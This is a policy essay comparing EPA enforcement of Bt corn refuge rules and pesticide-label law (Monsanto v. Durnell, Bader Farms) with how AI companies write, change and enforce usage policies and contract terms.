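Every buyer had to sign a grower agreement that bound them to the refuge rule. Syngenta had to keep the agreements for three years, tell EPA how much of its seed had gone to people who had signed one, and submit any change affecting the refuge terms 30 days before making it. It also had to write to every grower about the rule at least once a year and follow up on credible tips. An independent firm had to survey a representative sample of growers, and trained people had to visit farms.

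If a visit found a violation, the company had to respond and visit again the next year. EPA describes the first response as a warning letter and more help with the refuge. A grower with "significant" violations two years in a row would lose access to Syngenta's insect-resistant corn for the following year. Dealers who failed to tell growers about the rule could lose the right to sell the product. Syngenta had to report to EPA on all of this each year, including the number of growers it had cut off.

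The ban covered only one company's products, so a farmer Syngenta cut off could still buy Bt corn from a competitor, just as someone who loses an account with one AI company can open one with another. Syngenta and Monsanto both sold corn containing the same protein, Cry1Ab. If Syngenta turned away a careless farmer who then bought Monsanto's corn, Syngenta lost the sale and insects had the same exposure to it.

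### What farmers admitted and what the companies found

The companies' reports to EPA were not public, but the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. *Complacency on the Farm* (Jaffe 2009) compares the two ways the companies measured compliance. The figures below are for corn protected against corn borers, which has the longest record.

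| Year | Growers who said their refuge was big enough | Growers who said it was close enough | Farms that met both rules, by company visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 92% | 93% | not given |
| 2004 | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| 2005 | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| 2006 | 89% | 96% | 96% |
| 2007 | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| 2008 | 78% | 88% | 86% |

By 2008, farmers were mostly reporting lower compliance than company inspectors found. The gap was wide for "stacked" corn, which resists both corn borers and rootworms. In an anonymous survey, 72 percent of its growers said their refuge was big enough and 66 percent said it was close enough. If those answers were accurate, between 38 and 66 percent of growers met both rules, but company visits put full compliance at 86 percent.

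The companies picked the farms from their own customer lists, using unpublished criteria. Their employees and dealers inspected the farms. Jaffe thought that inspectors who did not want to lose a customer would probably give the farmer the benefit of the doubt.

The survey moved from the telephone to the internet in 2007, and farmers may have been more willing to admit a violation online than to a caller. The companies acknowledged that the switch could account for some of the drop. But compliance measured by farm visits also fell, from 96 to 86 percent in two years, so at least part of the decline was probably real.

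Even the early figures may have been too high. The companies' 2003 survey put the share of growers meeting the size rule at 92 percent. *Planting Trouble Update* (Jaffe, 2003) cites Agriculture Department data in which 19 percent of Bt corn farms in Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska broke the rule. Thirteen percent planted no refuge at all, as did 23 percent of small farms. The survey that EPA required in 2010 left out Corn Belt growers with fewer than 200 acres of corn, the group with the worst record.

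Violations mattered more as Bt corn spread. In 2005 it covered 35 percent of US corn acres, and a farmer without a refuge could rely on neighbors' ordinary corn to serve as one. By 2008 it covered 57 percent, and in some places 80 percent of fields. Jaffe estimated that the area out of compliance grew from 2.3 million acres to 13.2 million, about the area Iowa plants with corn. The estimate is rough because it assumes violators had average-sized farms and compares a telephone survey with an internet survey.

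### Three growers cut off

Between 2003 and 2007, the companies found 541 significant violations on farms. They reported three revocations, all in 2006, and said the other first-time offenders had all complied the following year. A search found no later count.

Some of this leniency came from the rule itself, which obliged a company to act only after a grower committed significant violations in two consecutive years. A farmer could skip his refuge, get a letter, plant a refuge for a season while he expected a visit, and then skip it again. The companies themselves also judged whether he had improved.

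The seed companies didn't publish what counted as a "significant" violation, arguing that if farmers knew the threshold, some would break the rule by slightly less. The argument is sensible, and AI companies have a similar reason not to disclose what triggers their filters. But the secrecy also kept outsiders from checking whether a company applied its own standard fairly.

In their reports, the companies mostly attributed violations to circumstances such as last-minute planting decisions and confusion among farmers who grew several types of Bt corn with different distance rules. Nearly a quarter of growers could not state the size and distance rules without prompting, so confusion certainly contributed. Jaffe replied that about two-thirds of the violations found on farms from 2003 to 2008 were significant, which makes it unlikely that most of these farmers only narrowly missed the requirements.

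The industry was more optimistic in public. Nick Storer, who chaired the companies' joint committee, said of the 2009 season that the "overwhelming majority of growers are in full or partial compliance", according to ISAAA's *ABSTC Reports IRM Stable Compliance and Requirements* (2010). Under EPA's rules, growers in "partial compliance" were out of compliance, because they had met some conditions and missed others.

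Seed companies had a reason to be strict, since resistance would ruin their own product. But as with the farmers, a company that turned a customer away would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The companies also reported compliance jointly, so EPA could not tell from the totals whose customers complied least. Jaffe wanted EPA to set a target for each company, such as 90 percent compliance, and to fine companies that missed it or limit their sales.

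### Using sales records to choose farms

When EPA renewed the registrations in 2010, it tightened the conditions but did not go that far. Outside firms had to carry out the farm visits, and two-thirds of the visits had to be in regions where the risk of resistance was highest. Companies had to search their sales records for growers who had bought Bt seed and little or no refuge seed. A grower who committed a second significant violation within five years, even if not in consecutive years, would lose access to Bt seed. By 2013 every seed bag or its tag had to state the size of the refuge.

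The next round of 3,053 farm inspections found 41 percent of growers out of compliance, according to eNewsPF, up from the 15 percent the companies had reported in 2010. The American Corn Growers Association attributed the rise to the use of sales records. Inspectors were now visiting the likeliest violators, so the 41 percent doesn't represent all growers, and compliance had not necessarily worsened. But the earlier inspections had evidently missed many violators whom the companies could have found in their own records.

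Companies still preferred correcting violators to punishing them. Mike Smith, of the industry committee, called the visits an effective way to find violators and "provide assistance so that they can achieve compliance". He said in Ag Proud's *Report shows increased refuge compliance in 2012* that the vast majority of growers out of compliance in 2011 complied in 2012. Help was probably enough for farmers who had misunderstood the rule.

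### Resistant rootworms in Iowa

In 2009 researchers in Iowa found rootworms that had become resistant to Bt corn, the first demonstrated case in that pest. They concluded that too few refuges may have contributed. EPA relied on the companies for its information about resistance, but it did not learn of this case from them. According to the Inspector General, the companies denied the findings.

EPA required a company to stop selling the affected corn in a region only once resistance there had been confirmed. One company disputed both EPA's view that resistance had occurred and the need for a plan. It conceded only after the growing season was over, too late for a plan to help. One person told the auditors that a company showed no interest when they phoned to report something odd in a field. Farmers and scientists had no direct way to report resistance to EPA.

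The agency agreed to set one up and to require companies to prepare their plans in advance. It also said it would publish compliance reports. EPA's overview now mentions public summaries of some reports, but getting the full reports still requires a Freedom of Information request. The agency has also begun phasing out corn with only one toxin against rootworms.

### Refuge seed in the same bag

Meanwhile, the companies had begun removing the farmer's choice by mixing refuge seed into the bag. In 2010 EPA approved the first such product, Pioneer's Optimum AcreMax 1 (ISAAA, *U.S. EPA Approves Insect Refuge 'In-The-Bag' Seed Product*, 2010). The mix replaced the separate rootworm refuge and cut it from 20 percent to 10, but farmers still had to plant a refuge for corn borers. Later mixes contained the whole refuge that a Corn Belt farmer needs, 5 percent for corn with several toxins. Farmers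 plant these mixes like any other seed, and in EPA's words compliance is "therefore assured".

The share of surveyed growers who planted only premixed seed rose from 18 percent in 2013 to 47 percent in 2014, according to Seed World, and another 27 percent planted at least one premixed product. The Inspector General reported average compliance of 75 percent for 2011 to 2014, based on company figures that EPA did not verify. EPA and the companies credited premixed seed with raising compliance. If they are right, the rate rose because fewer farmers had a rule to break. Training an AI model to refuse a request similarly removes a choice from the user.

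But mixed seed has biological drawbacks. Caterpillars crawl from plant to plant, so one that hatches on ordinary corn may move to a Bt plant and die, which leaves fewer ordinary moths to mate with the resistant ones. Bt pollen also drifts onto the ordinary ears. In one Texas study, 52 to 76 percent of the kernels on those ears contained at least one Bt toxin. A weak dose can kill ordinary caterpillars while sparing those with one copy of a resistance gene, which speeds up resistance.

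In *Evaluation of structured and seed-blend refuges for corn earworm* (2026), Vyavhare, Buntin and colleagues measured the loss in field experiments in Texas and Georgia. They planted plots of ordinary corn, Bt corn, and a mix with 20 percent ordinary seed, then put cages over the soil to catch emerging moths. The mixed plots should have produced a fifth as many moths as the ordinary plots, but they produced only 61 to 91 percent of that number. The 20 percent mix therefore worked like a separate refuge of about 12 to 18 percent.

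Two of the five researchers work for Bayer, which sells Bt corn and would not have wished for this result. Results of earlier studies ranged from no difference to a 70 percent loss. These findings all concern the earworm, which is mainly a southern problem, and the experiment counted moths rather than measuring resistance.

### The South, where farmers still have to plant a refuge

For that reason EPA does not accept premixed seed alone in cotton regions. Its scientific advisers recommended not selling it there at all, according to DTN's *How to Save Bt* (2020). EPA lets southern farmers use it if they also plant a separate refuge of 20 percent. Only about 10 percent do, according to surveys cited by Vyavhare and colleagues. For most of the others, the seed in the bag is probably the only refuge. That refuge amounts to 3 to 5 percent of their corn if the 5 percent bags lose as much as the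 experimental mix did.

The earworm has become resistant to several of the older Bt proteins. Martin (2026) reported in December, in *Bt Corn Stands Strong Against Insect Threats*, that Bt corn still gave complete protection against another pest, the fall armyworm, in South Carolina trials. Corn with a newer protein, Vip3A, did best against the earworm, and the older proteins had lost some of their effect. Scientists have already detected resistance to Vip3A in a few areas.

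Farmers who skipped their refuges are only partly to blame for the earworm's resistance. Earworms are exposed to the same proteins in cotton, where southeastern growers do not have to plant a refuge, so exposure would have been heavy even if every corn grower had complied. EPA never expected refuges to prevent resistance altogether, and it considers them largely successful at delaying it. No one has measured how much sooner resistance developed because of the missing refuges.

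In 2020 EPA proposed much stricter enforcement. A southern grower who failed to plant a required separate refuge one year would lose access to all of the seed company's Bt corn for two years, including premixed seed, according to Focus on Agriculture (2020). Companies would have to visit farms that bought corn requiring a separate refuge, and restrict supplies to any dealer who got fewer than 95 percent of customers to sign the agreement.

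The National Cotton Council questioned whether EPA had the legal authority to penalize growers, according to Agri-Pulse's *Objections raised to EPA proposal to protect use of Bt traits*. Corn growers objected to a separate plan to double the refuge seed in Corn Belt bags to 10 percent, because EPA had given no data on how much it would help (NCGA (2020)). EPA issued a revised framework in 2021, but the framework's overview still lists 5 percent for those bags and describes a warning letter followed by possible loss of access after two consecutive years.

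More recently, EPA has proposed requiring growers to buy refuge seed along with their Bt seed. Farmers could still choose not to plant the refuge seed, but they would already have paid for it. In NC State University's *How social science helps keep bugs off corn* (2026), Dominic Reisig, an entomologist at the university, calls the idea a step in the right direction that still puts too much of the responsibility on growers. He and the social scientist Katherine Dentzman say that companies have little incentive to sell refuge seed and that high-yielding non-Bt varieties are scarce. They suggest tracking seed through the supply chain to make sure that dealers sell enough refuge seed. New varieties take about five years to reach the market, so even a willing company could not offer better refuge seed quickly.

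## Monsanto v. Durnell and Bader Farms: who pays when a label fails

A farmer who ignores a pesticide label can face a fine from the state. Someone hurt by the pesticide may also sue the company that made it for damages. EPA's approval of the label can block such a suit, as the US Supreme Court held in June 2026 in a case about the weedkiller Roundup. But a Missouri peach farm had already won $15 million from Monsanto and its partner BASF for damage from dicamba, even though other farmers had sprayed it illegally.

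### What a state may add to a federal label

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a rule called preemption. Congress can specify in a statute how much state law it means to displace, as it did in FIFRA. Under FIFRA's "Uniformity" provision, a state may not impose requirements for pesticide labeling or packaging "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. States keep their power over sale and use, which let Indiana set its own last day for spraying dicamba. A state could even ban a pesticide.

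The provision plainly stops a state legislature from ordering its own warning. Its effect on failure-to-warn claims is less clear. In such a claim, an injured person argues that the seller should have disclosed a danger and asks a jury for damages. The Supreme Court treats the legal duty behind the claim as a state labeling requirement because it sets a standard the label must meet.

In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), farmers complained that Dow had not warned them that its pesticide would stunt crops in a certain kind of soil. The Court held that FIFRA bars only state duties that go beyond the federal ones or differ from them. FIFRA already prohibits selling a "misbranded" pesticide, including one whose label lacks a necessary warning, so a state may award damages for breaking an equivalent duty. But if an EPA regulation calls for the word "CAUTION", a jury cannot hold a company liable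 for failing to print "DANGER". The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the farmers' claim matched the federal standard.

In Bates, EPA had waived its review of whether Dow's product worked, so the decision left room for argument about dangers that EPA had studied and decided not to put on the label.

### Roundup and the missing cancer warning

John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued Monsanto in a Missouri court in 2019. After a nine-day trial, the jury awarded him $1.25 million only because the label carried no cancer warning. It rejected his claims that Monsanto had been negligent and had designed the product badly, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*.

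EPA has concluded since 1991 that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, is unlikely to cause cancer in people. It kept that view after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. In 2022, a federal appeals court threw out EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, but EPA has never required a cancer warning.

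In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a manufacturer must use the label EPA approved until EPA approves or requires another. Roundup's approved label had no cancer warning. Durnell's claim would have required Monsanto to add one, so it imposed a requirement "in addition to" and "different from" the federal one, and FIFRA barred it. In 2008, the Court had applied much the same reasoning under a nearly identical provision to medical devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration.

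Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. She argued that the federal requirements come from the statute and EPA's regulations, not from the approval of one company's label. FIFRA and Missouri law both require companies to give adequate warnings, so in her view Durnell's claim added no new requirement. She relied on a sentence in FIFRA that says registration is never a defense to an offense under the Act and counts only as initial evidence that the label complies. She reasoned that if EPA's approval can be wrong, it cannot settle what the law requires.

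The majority replied that this sentence concerns EPA's own enforcement, not state lawsuits. It also doubted that EPA would ever penalize a company for using an approved label, and the government's lawyer had told the justices that EPA does not do so. Jackson pointed out that in 1999 EPA approved a Roundup label with no warning that the product could leak onto the user, then later found the label inadequate and fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. Her example undercuts the government's assurance, but the majority had said that its reading of the statute would hold even if EPA did bring such a case.

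Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately that Congress probably lacks the power to control how someone uses a locally bought pesticide in their own backyard, which would make the ban on misuse unconstitutional in many situations. No other justice joined his opinion, so the ban stands.

### Which suits survive

The ruling affects many other cases. Tens of thousands of Roundup cases were pending, according to WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*. The Supreme Court soon sent a $28 million California award back to the lower court (Law360, *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*). A proposed $7.25 billion class action settlement was also pending, and Goldfarb writes in *What Durnell Ruling Means For Mo. Roundup Settlement* that the ruling forecloses the legal theory behind most of the claims in that class action. Larry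 Ebner, whose Atlantic Legal Foundation welcomed the decision, thinks it effectively ends every unresolved failure-to-warn suit over Roundup (Ebner (2026), in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*).

Some claims against manufacturers remain. FIFRA's provision covers only labeling and packaging, so on its face it does not block a claim that the product was badly designed, though Durnell's jury had rejected that claim. A company that leaves off a warning EPA did require can still be sued, because the state would be requiring the same warning as EPA. The majority also left Bates in place for claims that a pesticide did not work as its label said, since EPA does not evaluate that when it approves a label.

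The ruling did much less for people who use pesticides. Western Growers' *Supreme Court Limits Glyphosate Warning Claims* (2026), a trade group's advice to farm businesses, warns that they may still face claims over drift, negligence, workplace safety or a failure to follow the label. Hockenberry and colleagues think the ruling confirms their view that the label system shifts blame from manufacturers to farmers. But that argument fits Durnell's case poorly, because Monsanto won on the ground that EPA had approved the label, not by showing that he had misused Roundup.

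### Bader Farms and the unlawful sprayers

The peach farm's case depended on Monsanto's sale of seed rather than on an approved herbicide label. Monsanto began selling dicamba-tolerant cotton seed in 2015 and soybean seed in 2016, before farmers could legally spray dicamba over the crops. It warned farmers that such spraying was illegal, both by letter and in a pink notice on each bag of cotton seed. Many farmers sprayed anyway. By July 2016, people in Missouri's Bootheel, the state's southeastern corner, had filed 115 complaints of dicamba drift.

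Bader Farms sued Monsanto and BASF, arguing that the companies had designed an unsafe system and failed to warn of its risks. BASF received a payment for every acre planted with the seed. In 2020 a jury awarded the farm $15 million for lost peaches and $250 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The $15 million alone is 15,000 times Indiana's fine for a farmer who harms a neighbor with a restricted pesticide.

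The companies objected that nobody could tell whose dicamba had reached the orchard, a problem that also defeats many state inspectors. In *Bader Farms, Inc. v. Monsanto Company* (2022), the Eighth Circuit ruled that the farm did not need to identify the source. The farm argued that its neighbors would not have sprayed dicamba in summer without seed that could survive it, and Monsanto's was the only such seed on the market.

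Their other defense was that the blame should stop with the farmers, who had broken the law and ignored clear warnings. An earlier ruling by the same court seemed to support this. Arkansas counties had sued makers of cold medicine over the cost of dealing with methamphetamine, which criminals made from the medicine, and the court had ruled that the criminals' acts broke the chain of responsibility. The judges in Bader's case found two differences. The drug companies had no connection with the criminals, whereas Monsanto had licenses and technology-use agreements with the farmers, which gave it some control over them. Cold medicine also had a lawful use, but the main benefit of Monsanto's seed was that it tolerated dicamba, and no farmer could lawfully get that benefit before EPA approved a suitable spray.

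The court decided only that the jury should determine whether Monsanto shared the blame for the farmers' misuse, and it thought a reasonable jury could have blamed the farmers alone. The ruling does not make sellers always liable for their customers' misuse. It mattered that Monsanto had foreseen the problem, since a slide at the meeting where it decided to launch the seed listed illegal spraying as a risk. The court also noted that Monsanto had chosen not to enforce its licenses and had refused to investigate complaints in the Bootheel in 2015 and 2016.

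Under this reasoning, an AI company's failure to use its power to close users' accounts could count against it. The second difference would usually help the company, because most people can get the main benefit of a chatbot without misusing it.

#### The punitive damages

The trial judge had cut the punitive award from $250 million to $60 million and made both companies responsible for all of it. The Eighth Circuit threw out the punitive award but kept the $15 million. It agreed that there was enough evidence of "reckless indifference" to punish the companies. But Missouri law requires jurors to judge each company's fault separately, and the jury instructions on punitive damages had mentioned only Monsanto. The court ordered a new trial on punitive damages alone and did not decide whether $60 million was too much.

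Monsanto then settled. Bader Farms received its compensatory damages in full, with interest, according to the *Judgment on Remand* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The trial judge ruled that BASF owed no punitive damages and dismissed the case. In *Bader Farms, Inc. v. BASF Corporation* (2024), the Eighth Circuit reversed him and again ordered a new trial, while accepting that a jury might put all the blame on Monsanto. A search found no account of what happened next.

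Bader Farms was one of more than 100 growers to sue over dicamba, and in June 2020 Bayer offered up to $400 million to settle such claims, according to Claims Journal (2022).

### Certainty or compensation

Manufacturers have wanted a single set of rules for more than a century. In 1910, according to Hockenberry and colleagues, they told Congress that complying with different state laws was "very expensive". Pesticide companies today have a better argument than cost, because EPA reviews the science on a pesticide and weighs its benefits and risks, whereas a jury sees one sick person and hears from experts hired by each side. Paul Clement, Monsanto's lawyer, told the justices that they should not let "a single Missouri jury second-guess that judgment". It also seems unfair to make a company pay for using a label it could not lawfully change by itself.

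The majority thought EPA had enough ways to find out about new dangers. Companies must report evidence of harm, EPA must review each registration every 15 years, and anyone may petition EPA to change a label and go to court if it refuses. But a successful petition only changes the label and doesn't compensate people who are already ill.

Supporters of lawsuits also argue that litigation reveals information. In Bates the Court called lawsuits a "catalyst" that encourages companies to track injuries and update their labels, and Jackson repeated the point. Evidence at the Bader trial, for example, showed that Monsanto had deliberately blocked tests of how readily its new dicamba evaporated, to avoid results that might hurt its chances of approval. In February 2015 BASF told its technical staff about Monsanto's worry that field tests could affect EPA's decision. An agency that depends on a company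 for its data, as EPA partly did when it approved the product in 2016, will have trouble noticing which tests the company chose not to run.

Lawsuits can change a product even when the regulator sees no need. Bayer stopped putting glyphosate in the Roundup it sells for home use "exclusively to manage litigation risk", according to a company statement quoted in *Bayer won its Roundup case* (Savage, 2026). The lawsuits protected gardeners from a danger EPA had missed if glyphosate causes cancer, but if EPA is right, they removed a useful product from stores with no safety benefit.

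### What official approval would do for an AI company

Suppose Congress required AI developers to submit their usage policies to a federal agency, made the approved text binding on users, and copied FIFRA's uniformity provision. A chatbot then recommends a dangerous dose of a heart drug to a man, who takes it and dies. His widow sues, arguing that the policy should have warned users not to rely on the model for doses. If the agency had approved the policy without that warning, the company could point to Durnell, a defense it does not have today, and her claim would probably fail. She might still argue that the model was badly designed. The company would presumably draft the policy, as pesticide manufacturers draft their labels, so it would be protected by text it wrote itself.

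Leaving out the uniformity provision might not be enough, because courts can also find preemption where a company cannot obey federal and state law at once. The Supreme Court did so in 2011 for makers of generic drugs, whose labels had to match the brand-name labels. A general statement that approval is no defense might not work either, since the majority held that FIFRA's statement did not apply to state lawsuits.

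A law meant to preserve those suits would have to mention them explicitly. It could let juries treat the agency's approval as evidence, but not conclusive proof, that the company had taken care. Companies would reasonably object to paying damages over wording they were not allowed to change, so the law would also need to let them add warnings without asking the agency first. Developers would then add warnings in response to verdicts in different states, and would lose some of the uniformity that FIFRA gives pesticide companies.

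## AI usage policies as contracts: what companies can enforce

The United States has no law requiring people to follow an AI company's usage policy the way they must follow a pesticide label, so the company has to enforce the policy itself. It can easily close the account of a user who breaks the policy, but winning damages in court would be much harder.

### What the policies forbid

Anthropic had the longest list of prohibitions in Klyman's 2024 survey, and its current *Usage Policy* is still very detailed. The policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. It prohibits, among other things, designing weapons, tracking people without their consent and generating sexually explicit content. It specifically names fake reviews, so the customer who wanted two hundred of them for a restaurant would have little room to argue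 that they were allowed. It also forbids sustained, needless cruelty toward Anthropic's own models.

The policy also restricts how customers may use Claude, Anthropic's model, for decisions that can hurt someone. If Claude recommends refusing a loan or changing a patient's dose, a qualified person with the power to change that recommendation must review it first, and the borrower or patient must be told that AI was involved. Where the law allows, an insurer may let Claude pay a claim in full without that review, but a rejection requires it. If Claude controls machinery that could injure people, something other than the model must enforce the limits on speed or force.

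These requirements are closer to a pesticide label than the bans are, because an inspector could check them without asking what the user intended. But Anthropic sees only the request and the reply, so it can't tell whether a loan officer read the recommendation. States certify pesticide applicators, but Anthropic's customers decide who is qualified unless the law already requires a license for the work.

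OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban political campaigning outright. Anthropic bans only deceptive or invasive political activity and says it wants to leave room for legitimate political discourse and research. OpenAI also forbids real-money gambling and "unsolicited safety testing", and requires customers to get its approval before using its models for national security or law enforcement.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and has not changed since December 2024. It has no separate item on weapons, though its bans on illegal activity and on inciting violence would cover many cases. Google may make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work, or where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". EPA similarly weighs the harms of pesticides against their benefits, but it does so under a statute, and courts can review its decisions.

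The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) has stricter rules on offensive content. Its terms prohibit "vulgar" content and content that may upset someone, and require users to label any output they publish as AI-generated. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users of the downloadable model agree not to break the law with it or let others do so.

The companies disagree most about whether customers may train other models on a model's outputs. Anthropic forbids it without permission. OpenAI forbids it for models meant to replace its own, and the ban also covers using its models to grade or filter someone else's training data. Google's terms contain a similar ban, according to ConductAtlas, but DeepSeek expressly allows such training. McCabe (2026) offers a possible reason for the bans in *Shadow Derivatives*, arguing that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from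 the learning that accumulates through training and feedback.

### Who can change the rules, and how fast

A pesticide company must use its approved label until EPA approves or requires another, but an AI company can rewrite its usage policy at any time. OpenAI posted its latest version on October 21, 2026, and it took effect 30 days later. Anthropic's new policy was public at least 22 days before it took effect, and Anthropic emails customers when it makes such changes. DeepSeek gave its developers a week's notice, according to the dates on its *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026).

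*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 AI tools and found that the great majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. Many providers also disclaim any duty to get meaningful consent to the changes.

Quick policy changes let a company respond to a new kind of abuse in weeks, while states and EPA have needed almost nine years to put the 2017 rule on applicators into effect. Quick changes also leave customers with less to rely on. OpenAI's October revision requires companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models, so a firm already doing this had a month to get approval.

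Until the fall of 2022, developers submitted their applications to OpenAI for review and waited for approval. According to OpenAI's list of policy changes, the company stopped making them wait in October 2022, and in November it stopped requiring them to register applications at all. It said it would instead monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. In terms of pesticide regulation, OpenAI replaced advance registration of uses with later inspection.

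### From a flagged request to a closed account

The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the usual enforcement steps. Automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse. If Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email. After repeated violations, Google can remove the user's access to its AI tools or restrict their whole Google account. The user can appeal through a link in the notice.

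Anthropic also uses filters that can block an answer immediately, though it does not treat every blocked request as a violation. It may warn users, throttle their access, suspend them or close their accounts even if it only suspects a breach. DeepSeek can bar users from registering again, and it reports suspected crimes to the authorities. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

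All this can happen much faster than the Newburgh farmer's case, which took Indiana six months. The user also has fewer protections. FIFRA entitles a farmer to a hearing in his home county before EPA fines him, whereas a banned user appeals to the company that banned him.

Companies do not enforce every rule they write. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms prohibited such uses. Closer monitoring would catch more violations, but companies would also have to read more of what customers write in confidence.

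In serious cases a company may also publish what it found. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that covert influence operations had used its models, and in August that it had disrupted an Iranian misinformation campaign. Henderson and Lemley cite both cases and describe a hypothetical campaign that uses a version of ChatGPT that requires no login. The operators disguise their location, paste real people's social media posts into ChatGPT, and post its answers as replies.

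OpenAI's policy would forbid such a campaign because it prohibits deceit and impersonation. But the deception happens on the social media platform, where the operators pose as ordinary users. A request to answer a post looks the same whether the answer will appear under a real identity or a fake one. Without logins, OpenAI would have no accounts to close. Even if it blocked the operators, their replies would stay online. Publishing its findings would at least help the platform look for them.

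A count of closed accounts would not show how well a company's monitoring works, because it leaves out the violators the company missed. State complaint figures are a flawed measure of pesticide misuse for the same reason.

### What a court would probably enforce

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, wrote that as of early 2025 no AI developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its usage terms. There had been obvious test cases, such as people who used open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Henderson and Lemley concluded that most suits against users for breaking the terms would face "an uphill battle".

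The company would first have to show that the user agreed to its terms, which is usually easy. Courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a box, but not terms posted on a site that the user never noticed. A notice beside a sign-in button falls in between. Anthropic makes its usage policy part of every business customer's contract, so a company that signed up for Claude would have trouble denying that it had agreed.

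Ownership is a bigger problem. The owner of a copyrighted work can attach conditions to a license because copying the work without permission is unlawful. US copyright protects only works with a human author. A model's answers come from a machine, and OpenAI disclaims any ownership of them. An automated training process produces the model's weights, and Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not cover them either. If they are right, people may copy the weights without permission, and the license's conditions are not enforceable under copyright law. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily replace it with another program.

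A company could sue for breach of contract instead, but it might run into preemption, the doctrine that protected Monsanto in Durnell. The Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius, which had accused Google of copying lyrics that Genius did not own. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled against the social network X in a suit over the copying of its users' public posts, writing that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system". Other appeals courts have been far more willing to enforce such contracts, so the result may depend on where the company sues.

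By this reasoning, bans on training rival models are the weakest terms, because they restrict copying and competition. Narrow safety rules have a better chance of being enforced. Against the operators of the imaginary influence campaign, OpenAI could argue that the harm came from the deception and not from copying ChatGPT's text. Even if a judge agreed, OpenAI would have to prove how much money the breach cost it. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so someone who unknowingly shared one of the replies would owe OpenAI nothing.

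Computer-access law probably wouldn't help companies much. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer system without authorization or exceed the access they have, and for years many courts applied it to anyone who broke a website's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited it to people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that it covers a user who talks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer. A company would have a better case against someone who got around its login system.

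AI companies also have a selfish reason not to sue. They trained their models on other people's web pages, in some cases possibly against those sites' terms, and they are defending lawsuits over that training. A ruling that such terms bind everyone could help the plaintiffs.

### Statutes instead of company terms

Henderson and Lemley want legislatures, not companies, to decide which uses of AI are unlawful. They expect companies to enforce terms that keep out competitors long before terms that protect the public. They also think some safety terms do harm. A blanket ban on using AI for medical diagnosis could deny people useful help, and others discourage honest research into a model's faults. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing seems open to that second objection, although a company that sees an attack on its safeguards can't always tell whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal.

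One example of public enforcement is the San Francisco city attorney's August 2024 suit against the owners of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit sought civil penalties under California's law against unfair business practices, so it did not require the models' developers to act or their licenses to be valid.

Legislation is harder to use against propaganda because the First Amendment would probably stop lawmakers from banning much hate speech and disinformation. A private company can refuse to serve the people who produce it. Henderson and Lemley accept that this is an advantage of company terms. A statute could replace company rules on fraud and intimate images, but much political disinformation might still be left to company policy.

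California law requires some AI companies to include a specific term in their licenses. The state's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires certain AI providers to put a hidden marker in the content their systems generate, so that people can trace its origin. A provider that licenses its system to another company must include a contract term requiring that company to keep the marker working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the marker, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

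EPA used the same method with Bt corn when it required Syngenta to bind farmers by contract to plant refuges. California's law is stricter in one respect, because a licensee who keeps using the system after losing the license breaks state law as well as the contract. That should matter if the license itself turns out to be weak. But the 96 hours begin only when the provider learns of a violation, and the provisions that Henderson and Lemley describe do not require it to look for one. EPA required surveys and farm visits, though these missed many violators. Someone who downloads a copy from a third party may never have been a licensee.

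### Terms that protect the company

Although Henderson and Lemley doubt that usage bans can bind users, Newman and Sawicki worry that other terms in the same contracts bind them too well. Newman and Sawicki studied clauses on copyright, disputes, and the power to change terms, but not the usage bans. All 86 tools they studied had terms. Fifty-one percent required users to settle disputes in private arbitration, compared with the 66 percent another researcher found in online terms generally. But a substantial majority ruled out negligence claims against the provider and capped what an injured user could recover. Virtually all required users to compensate the provider for breaking a promise not to infringe copyright, even unknowingly.

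DeepSeek's terms limit its liability to $100 or a year's payments, whichever is more. A user who breaks the rules must cover DeepSeek's losses, including its lawyers' fees and any government fines it incurs in protecting its rights.

Both pairs of researchers can be right, because a company has to sue to enforce a ban on fake reviews but uses a waiver of negligence claims as a defense. When it sues over fake reviews, it has to prove the violation and show a loss. When someone sues it for negligence, it only has to produce the waiver. Where courts uphold such waivers, the company gets some of the protection that Monsanto got from EPA's approval, even though no agency has read the text.

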